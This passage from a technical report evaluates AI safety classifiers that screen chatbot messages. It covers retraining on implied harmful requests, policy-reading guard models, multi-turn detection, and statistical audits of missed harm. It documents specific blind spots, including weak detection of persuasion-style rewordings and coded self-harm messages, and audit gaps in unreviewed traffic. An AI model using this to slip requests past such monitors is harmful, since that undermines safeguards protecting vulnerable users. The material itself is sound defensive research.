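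With ladders on both sides, the training data already contained harmful requests in indirect wording, and adding OR-Bench raised sensitivity on the 105 held-out requests slightly, from 89% to 91%. But the share of outside requests using persuasion, such as a claim that an expert endorses them, that the classifier caught fell from 36% to 4%. Someone who looked only at the held-out requests would have picked the version with OR-Bench.

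### Matched negatives and distillation

Karne had more success with harmless examples built to match the harmful ones. These came from 450 safe requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process, each written at all three levels. Alarming words then appeared under both labels, in every kind of wording.

Karne also added a distillation term, which penalises the new classifier for changing its mind about harmless examples. For each of these, the quantity that training tries to minimise is

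loss = −log p(correct label) + w × Σ sₖ log(sₖ / tₖ),

where sₖ is the new classifier's probability for verdict k, tₖ is the untouched classifier's, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. For harmful examples, Karne used only the first part, so training could still move their scores freely.

The matched negatives alone reduced Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%, and distillation reduced it to 4.8%. The second drop is about five prompts out of 250, so it could be chance, but on Llama Guard 3 the two changes together cut the rate from 30% to 13%. Qwen3Guard's sensitivity to implied requests hardly changed, but its sensitivity to persuasion fell from 36% to 23%, and its false-positive rate on XSTest was still 12 times that of the original classifier. A service that gets many medical or security questions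 might accept the lower sensitivity in return for fewer false positives, but one that faces determined users might not.

The training data must also include ordinary harmless messages. When Karne used the matched negatives without ordinary messages, the classifier gave very high scores to 7 to 11% of ordinary WildChat messages. Holding false alarms at 1% required a threshold of 0.9995, and sensitivity fell to 40%. In an earlier attempt, Karne took the harmless examples from a different chat collection, which also pushed the thresholds above 0.99. As with calibration, the safest choice is harmless text from the service where the classifier will run.

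### How far the improvement carries over

The 89% probably overstates what a developer would see in practice, because the same language model wrote the implied requests for both training and testing. On the outside tests, which are stronger evidence, ladders on both sides raised sensitivity from 44% to 55%, a useful but much smaller gain. Karne counts 24 outside benchmarks, but 21 of them are rewordings of a single benchmark, including translations and ciphers, so they are less varied than 24 separate benchmarks would be.

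The difference is even clearer at a strict threshold. When Karne allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of WildChat, the classifier retrained with matched negatives and distillation caught 60% of the answered implied requests. The original classifier caught about as many only at a 5% false-positive rate. On the outside tests, however, the retrained classifier caught 21% at its strict threshold, while the original caught 62% at its looser threshold.

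Loosening the threshold after retraining is also risky. When the threshold was set to give a 10% false-positive rate on WildChat, the version with ladders on both sides flagged 46% of XSTest's safe prompts.

A developer could probably improve on Karne's result by having several people and several language models write the ladders. Nobody has yet tested whether that closes the gap on outside requests.

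### A self-harm detector that met chatbot text

Ladders deal with differences in explicitness, but training data can also differ from real traffic in who wrote it and what it is about. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes a small self-harm detector that failed for these reasons. Its harmful examples came from a Reddit forum about suicide and its harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. On held-out posts it had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a false-positive rate of 1.8%.

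The researchers then ran the detector on 20,000 prompts and replies from a company's chatbot logs. The false-positive rate had fallen to 0.37%, but about 70% of the flags were wrong because self-harm was so rare in the logs. Zhang and Ren present the problem mainly as one of false refusals, but the detector also missed 64% of the self-harm. The following counts correspond to these percentages and include two remedies.

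| Version | Self-harm caught, out of 89 | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts only | 32 | 57 | 74 | 30% |
| Reddit posts, plus a "neutral" class from the logs | 83 | 6 | 18 | 82% |
| Suicide forum and log examples, without the teenage posts | 85 | 4 | 28 | 75% |

For both remedies, Zhang and Ren ran the original detector over the logs and had people check what it flagged. They removed duplicates from the false alarms and used a varied selection as new harmless examples. The first remedy added these examples as a third class alongside self-harm and teenage chat, while the second used them to replace the teenage chat.

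An earlier experiment showed that the style of the text mattered as well as the subject. When a language model paraphrased the Reddit test posts, sensitivity fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 1.8% to 1.9%. Some of the drop in sensitivity may come from lost content, since one published paraphrase omits the writer's statement that they feel alone.

The remedies probably work less well than the figures suggest. The new training examples and the test items came from the same logs, and Zhang and Ren kept only items on which all five annotators agreed, which would have removed many subtle cases. They also don't explain why adding harmless examples would help a detector catch so much of the harm it had missed. Collecting false alarms is still an easy way to get realistic harmless examples that resemble harm, but it can't supply examples of the harm a detector misses.

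### A written policy instead of examples

A language model that reads a written policy needs no training examples, so a developer can try one in an afternoon. Of the classifiers Karne tested without retraining, gpt-oss-safeguard caught the largest share of answered implied requests, at 55%, and flagged 4.0% of XSTest's safe prompts. The best retrained Qwen3Guard flagged a similar 4.8% of the safe prompts and caught 88% of a smaller set of requests. Karne's policies listed categories of harm taken from other classifiers. A policy that explained how people imply a harmful aim might do better, but Karne did not test one.

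It is hard to set a low false-positive rate on these models. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared their own trained classifier with several models that reason about a policy before giving a verdict. The test set has 3,195 requests and 4,338 replies, including grey-area cases. The table shows the share of harmful items each model caught when allowed to flag at most 5% or 10% of the harmless ones.

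| Model | Requests, 5% | Requests, 10% | Replies, 5% | Replies, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard (trained) | 78.6% | 88.6% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (reads the policy) | 66.1% | 84.4% | 39.5% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger model (reads the policy) | 62.3% | 70.4% | 31.0% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (reads the policy) | 46.6% | 87.3% | 31.0% | 78.6% |

DeepSeek's results show why the limit on false positives matters. Its ordinary verdicts flag 8.6% of harmless requests and catch about 87% of harmful ones, nearly as many as the trained classifier catches when it flags 10% of harmless requests. To get DeepSeek's false positive rate below 5%, the researchers had to raise the threshold on its scores. The stricter threshold discards nearly half of the correct flags because reasoning models' scores tend to bunch near 0 or 1, as gpt-oss-safeguard's did in Karne's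 tests.

Ovalle and colleagues wrote both the policy and the test, and they trained their classifier on that policy, which gives the classifier an advantage. These results don't separate out the grey-area cases, so the table doesn't measure sensitivity to subtle harm. On public benchmarks that they filtered to match their policy, the best reasoning model had a slightly higher average F1 than their classifier. The classifier used between a third and a fourteenth of the computing power per item that the policy readers in the table needed.

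Some models that accept a policy make little use of it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking content that broke a rule and deleting that rule while keeping the others, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for applying policies, did so in only 36%. A model whose verdicts don't change when a rule is removed may also fail to respond when a rule about implied harm is added.

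Complicated policies are also hard to apply. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five classifiers that accept a policy, and found them far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Checking each rule separately helped, so a developer should try that before concluding that a model can't apply the policy.

### More of the conversation

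Some harm depends on earlier messages, so a classifier trained on single messages cannot learn to recognise it, however many it sees.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports a test of a detector on attacks spread over several messages. Giving the detector all the user's messages, instead of only the latest, cut false alarms from 51% to 22% of harmless conversations and misses from 6.3% to 4.2% of harmful ones.

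Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (*MindGuard*, 2026) trained a classifier to judge each user message in light of the conversation so far. They started from Qwen3Guard and trained it on 5,812 labelled messages from simulated therapy sessions. The harmless examples included past trauma, metaphors such as "drowning in work", and passing thoughts of death from people with strong reasons to live. Because these sound like a crisis, alarming words appear under both labels, as in Karne's best version.

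For the test, ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the messages. The next table gives the share of harmless messages that each classifier flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 90% or 95% of the unsafe ones.

| Classifier | False positives at 90% sensitivity | False positives at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, 8 billion parameters | 3.1% | 5.4% |
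| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 82.2% | 93.1% |

At 90% sensitivity, MindGuard would raise about 34 false alarms on the harmless messages, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard about 92. But only around 42 messages were unsafe, so catching one more or one fewer changes sensitivity by more than two percentage points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of context, because Farinhas and colleagues did not test MindGuard without the earlier messages. The extreme figures for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard may come from the same clustering of scores that Ovalle and colleagues describe.

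A classifier can receive a whole conversation and still ignore most of it. Changing one earlier message while keeping the last one fixed can test for this. *DailySafe* (2026) does this with chat models in 60 everyday situations. In one, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user has said that their vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the plan in 3% of trials when the danger was present and 73% when it was absent. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 17% and 85%. Current models evidently use earlier messages, though they also hesitated over many safe plans. These results come from chatbots whose replies were graded by another model, and a small classifier could do much worse.

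*CompanionSafe* (2026) describes making pairs of training examples by cutting a conversation at the first harmful reply from an AI companion. The part that ends just before that reply becomes the safe example, and the part that includes it becomes the unsafe one. Because the two are nearly identical, the classifier can't tell them apart by topic. These pairs teach it to spot a harmful reply, but not that an earlier message can change the meaning of a later one. To teach that, a developer also needs pairs like those in *DailySafe*, which have the same last message but different histories.

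Classifiers for robots may need more than text to recognise implied harm. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* suggests that they may need to reason about what an action will lead to, and leaves testing such classifiers to future work.

### What to try first

The changes below are ordered from least effort to most. At each step, the developer should set the false-positive rate to a level acceptable for the service and measure sensitivity on subtle requests that the developer's own generator answers. A change that raises sensitivity only by allowing more false alarms does not count as an improvement.

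1. **Give the classifier the whole conversation.** Test it on pairs with the same last message, where one earlier message decides whether the request is harmful. The verdict should change with that message, in both directions. Count false alarms per conversation as well as per message.
2. **Try a model that reads a written policy.** Delete the rule that a harmful case breaks, and check that the verdict changes to "safe". Then check that the model can meet the false-positive limit without losing most of its correct flags. If it can't, it may still work as a second check behind a screener, where more false alarms are tolerable.
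3. **Fine-tune on ladders for both harmful and harmless requests.** Use the service's own messages for the harmless side. The new classifier should beat the old one on subtle requests that people wrote, as well as on rewrites by the model that produced the training data. Its false-positive rate on indirect harmless wording should stay close to its rate on ordinary messages.
4. **If it now overreacts to alarming words, add matched negatives and a distillation term.** False alarms on a set like XSTest should fall, while sensitivity to persuasion and other outside rewordings should stay above that of the classifier before any retraining. Run the same check after adding any ready-made set of harmless prompts, since OR-Bench's did their damage there.

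## Estimating misses in live traffic

After improving a classifier on test cases, a developer still has to find out what it misses in real use, where people phrase things in ways no test author thought of. These misses are hard to count because a missed conversation looks the same as a harmless one until somebody reads it.

### Verification bias

Suppose a company's reviewers read only the conversations that its classifier flags. They will learn how many flags are false alarms, but they won't find any misses. If the company then counts only the few misses that users complained about, the classifier will seem to catch nearly everything.

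Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) explains that it arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test, and a study includes only people who got it. Leaving out the others removes missed cases, which makes sensitivity look too high, and healthy people who tested negative, which makes specificity look too low.

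An extreme example is a study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. All 1,366 children in the study had had their appendix removed, and a child without that pain would rarely have had the operation. This selection made the pain seem useless as a sign, with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%.

The error can be large. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, reanalysed data on a breast cancer test that shines light through the tissue. Of the 900 patients tested, only 88 had a biopsy. Sensitivity was 79% among those 88, but 29% after correcting for the patients who had no biopsy.

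The published percentages imply that doctors biopsied about 37 of 67 patients with a positive result, but only 51 of 833 with a negative one. Seven of those 51 had cancer. Each of the 51 represents about 16 patients with negative results, so the seven missed cancers scale up to an estimate of about 114.

This correction assumes that doctors chose at random whom to biopsy among patients with the same result. They probably chose patients with other worrying signs, in which case 29% is too low. The 95% interval is also wide, roughly 18% to 55%. A company with its own logs can avoid the first problem by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations.

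### Sampling the unflagged traffic

The remedy has five steps.

1. Take a period of traffic and divide it by score into flagged conversations, those just below the threshold, and the rest.
2. Choose conversations at random from each group, at a rate fixed in advance, and record the rate. It can be higher near the threshold, where misses should be more common, but it must be above zero everywhere.
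3. Have people label the chosen conversations without seeing the score or the flag. Kohn and colleagues warn that reviewers who know a test's result tend to agree with it, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity.
4. Give each harmful conversation a weight of one divided by its sampling rate. If reviewers read one in 50, each harmful conversation they find stands for 50.
5. Divide the total weight of the flagged harmful conversations by the total weight of all the harmful ones. The result is the estimated sensitivity.

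Here is an invented example with 100,000 conversations.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Weight | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 1,900 | 50 | 4 | 200 |

The estimated sensitivity is 300 ÷ 600, or 50%. Without the weights, the same reviewed conversations would give an estimate of 300 ÷ 329, or 91%.

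The last row is the weakest part of the estimate because the audit found only four harmful conversations there, and a repeat might easily find one or ten. The 95% range for that group runs from about 55 to 510 harmful conversations, which puts sensitivity between 33% and 66%.

Sampling heavily near the threshold finds more misses but does not make the estimated total more precise. In the example, reviewers find 29 missed conversations, compared with about nine if they had spread the same 2,900 reviews evenly over the unflagged traffic. But nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group. This matters for subtle harm, which tends to get low scores. Sampling less heavily near the threshold, with about 370 reviews just below it and 2,530 further down, would reduce the uncertainty by about a tenth. The extra cases found near the threshold are still valuable as training examples, since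 they are real harm that the classifier missed.

### Weighted sampling in production

Pinterest uses weighted sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the method. In production, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

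number of views × (risk score + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps every item in the running. The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and affects only which items are chosen. A language model, which people check, then labels them.

Compared with sampling by views alone, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it also narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. With a less accurate simulated score, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals widened by up to 63%. Giving the score too much weight also widened the interval, which was 2.9 times as wide with the score raised to the fourth power as with the unmodified score. The simulated violations mostly had high scores, so the gains would probably be smaller for harm that a classifier scores low.

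The constant ε serves the same purpose as the rule that no group's sampling rate can be zero. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) studies cheap models that filter database records for expensive ones. It explains that without this safeguard, if the cheap model gives low scores to a whole class of true cases, the sample will contain none of them and the estimate of sensitivity will be biased. The paper therefore mixes score-based sampling with uniform sampling. If half the draws are uniform, every record has at least half the chance of selection it would have in a purely uniform sample.

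*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes a second Pinterest system that uses the weights to estimate misses. Its model decides which possibly low-quality items go to human reviewers. It passes 42% of its items without review, and audits of those items give an estimated miss rate of 13.2%. For each item, the system stores the score, the threshold, the model version and the probability of an audit, which is needed to calculate the weights later.

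That estimate has two limitations for auditing a safety classifier. Gao and colleagues cap very large weights, which makes the result more stable but can understate misses among items that auditors rarely sample. The 13.2% also covers only items that simpler filters had left undecided, so it excludes anything bad that those filters let through.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited how Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for mental health support, handles signs of suicidal thoughts and self-injury in real conversations. They also ran four published safety tests, and every model scored close to 100% on two of them. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't recheck the labels.

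Ash has two defences. The model that generates its replies is trained to recognise risk and can offer crisis resources, such as the US crisis line, 988. Separately, a two-stage classifier runs on the user's messages. The first stage is a screener tuned to catch as much as possible. It works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A slower language model then checks the messages that the screener flags. If it confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

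The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Having clinicians read all 20,000 would have been very expensive, so a language model judged each conversation four times. Two clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged and the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

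| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings, out of four, in which the judge had to see risk | 1 | 3 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier and sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources from Ash | 3 | 0 | 3 |

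If all 456 catches were correct, the classifier's apparent sensitivity is 456 ÷ (456 + 80), or about 85%. It was 87% in the first month and 82% in the second, but the judge's rule changed in between, so the difference doesn't show a decline. Stamatis and colleagues give one count of misses for both stages, so it is unclear how many of the 80 the screener missed and how many the second stage wrongly dismissed.

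### The conversations nobody reviewed

No clinician checked the 456 catches, but if a tenth of them were false alarms, sensitivity would fall only to 84%. Clinicians could have estimated how many were false alarms by reading 100 of the catches mixed in with the missed conversations. The mixing would also have kept them from knowing what the classifier had decided.

The bigger gap is the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. The judge had rated some of the December ones risky in one or two readings, which would have been enough for a review in September. Any risk that both the judge and the classifier missed is in this group, and the audit cannot count it. The apparent sensitivity of 85% therefore has its own verification bias, because the judge's flags determine which conversations are reviewed.

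Stamatis and colleagues report that the whole system failed in 3 of 800 flagged conversations (0.38%), and call this figure a lower bound because clinicians reviewed only a selected subset. The figure is also low because the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk. Without those, the rate is 3 of 536, or 0.56%. Strictly, only the count of three is a lower bound, because the rate could fall if a fuller review found many more missed conversations in which Ash had offered help.

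### When the generator catches what the classifier misses

Ash offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that its classifier missed. In Karne's tests, by contrast, the generator tended to answer the same softly worded requests that the classifiers missed.

One user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with red meaning "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. A generator that follows the conversation has an advantage in catching subtle harm like this, which depends on earlier messages.

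All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. Stamatis and colleagues regard these as edge cases.

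The figure of 77 out of 80 probably overstates Ash's performance. Clinicians reviewed a conversation only if the judge had flagged it as risky. The judge and Ash are both language models, so signs of risk that one detects are likely to be easier for the other to detect, and conversations where both would have missed the risk were never counted. Offering a phone number is also a minimal standard for a good reply.

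### When reviewers find nothing

Slingshot AI could narrow the gap by having clinicians read a random sample of the 19,200. If they read 1,000 and found no risk in any of them, that would be reassuring, but it would not show that the other 18,200 contain none.

If a share *p* of conversations involve risk, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper limit on the true rate when the sample contains no such conversations. This is known as the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

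With 1,000 conversations, the limit is 0.3%, or about 58 of 19,200. If the classifier had missed all 58, its sensitivity would be 456 ÷ (456 + 80 + 58), or about 77%.

| Result of the extra review | Upper limit on further misses | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None in 1,000 | 58 | 77% |
| None in 3,000 | 19 | 82% |
| One in 1,000 | 91 | 73% |

The effect on the system as a whole could be larger. If Ash had also failed to offer help in all 58, the failures would rise from three to 61, about 10% of the conversations involving risk. Its record on the other 80 makes that unlikely, but the judge could recognise those 80, so they may not be representative of the ones it missed.

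The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise risk whenever they read it. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two reviewers independently checked 80 test conversations with an AI agent that takes food orders. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect. If clinicians recognised only 80% of the risk they read and found none in 1,000 conversations, there could be up to 72 further misses instead of 58.

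### How much depends on the definition

A count of misses also depends on what reviewers are told to look for. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. The model found 1,317 conversations (0.21%) that met a narrow definition, which required an identifiable real person to be explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. It found 30,394 (4.90%) under a broad definition, which required only that mental health come up, even in passing.

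Most of these conversations are not harmful, but the 23-fold difference would affect any measure of misses. A classifier that flagged exactly the 1,317 conversations would have a sensitivity of 100% under the narrow definition and about 4% under the broad one. An auditor comparing two periods should therefore use the same definition for both.

### Correcting a measured rate

The classifier that does the counting makes errors too, so the share of traffic it flags isn't the true prevalence. It flags some harmful cases and some harmless ones:

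share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the invented audit of 100,000 conversations, the classifier flagged 1%. Its sensitivity was 50%, and it wrongly flagged 700 of the 99,400 harmless conversations, so its specificity was 99.3%. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.6%, which matches the 600 harmful conversations in the table. The weighted sample already gave that figure, so the formula is useful only between audits, when a developer knows just the share of conversations the classifier flags.

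Suppose the share flagged rises to 1.2% the next month. If the error rates are unchanged, prevalence has risen from 0.6% to 1.0%. But prevalence could also have stayed at 0.6% while specificity fell from 99.3% to 99.1%, perhaps because a popular crime series led more users to ask about poisons. Someone has to review a fresh sample of flags to determine which happened.

### When the correction breaks down

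McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against human labels on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. They did not apply the correction, which would give a negative prevalence. A specificity of 95% implies about 31,000 false positives in this collection, but the classifier flagged only 30,394 conversations even under the broad definition. The table shows the corrected prevalence at several values of specificity, with sensitivity held at 87%.

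| Specificity | Corrected from 4.90% | Corrected from 0.21% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.1% | −5.8% |
| 97% | 2.3% | −3.3% |
| 99% | 4.5% | −0.9% |
| 99.9% | 5.5% | 0.1% |

A negative prevalence means that the error rates can't be right for the traffic they were applied to. The published rates imply that the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 validation conversations, but at the broad definition's rate it would have flagged about 18 in a random sample of that size. The validation figures therefore probably describe a different mix of conversations or a looser rule for flagging. The published 95% interval of 4.84% to 4.95% covers only sampling error, so it greatly understates the true uncertainty.

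The problem is worse when harm is rare, because even a tiny false-positive rate can produce as many flags as the true cases do. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used the model Jev to search police crash reports for rare cases involving pregnancy. It warns that when prevalence is near one in a thousand, the corrected count becomes meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect.

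A small validation sample can have the same effect. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to HIV tests on 225 pregnant women in East Africa. The tests were positive for 5.3% of the women, and the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. But the estimate of specificity came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The standard error of the corrected prevalence is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the prevalence itself.

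Low sensitivity can also make the estimate unreliable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, because the formula divides by it. For a classifier that catches 20% of subtle harm with a specificity of 99%, this value is 0.19, so the correction multiplies any error in the share flagged by about five.

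If the classifier flags nothing, the formula can't correct for misses, because it gives a prevalence of zero or less whatever the true prevalence is. For example, the automatic quality check on the food-ordering agent passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers found 23 defects.

In that case, the pass-or-fail check did not use the judgements of the language model that reviewed the conversations. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The model had often noticed problems, and in a later set of 220 conversations it wrote notes about possible bugs in 125. A developer whose classifier suddenly reports no harm should send some known harmful messages through the live system and check whether the flags appear in the logs.
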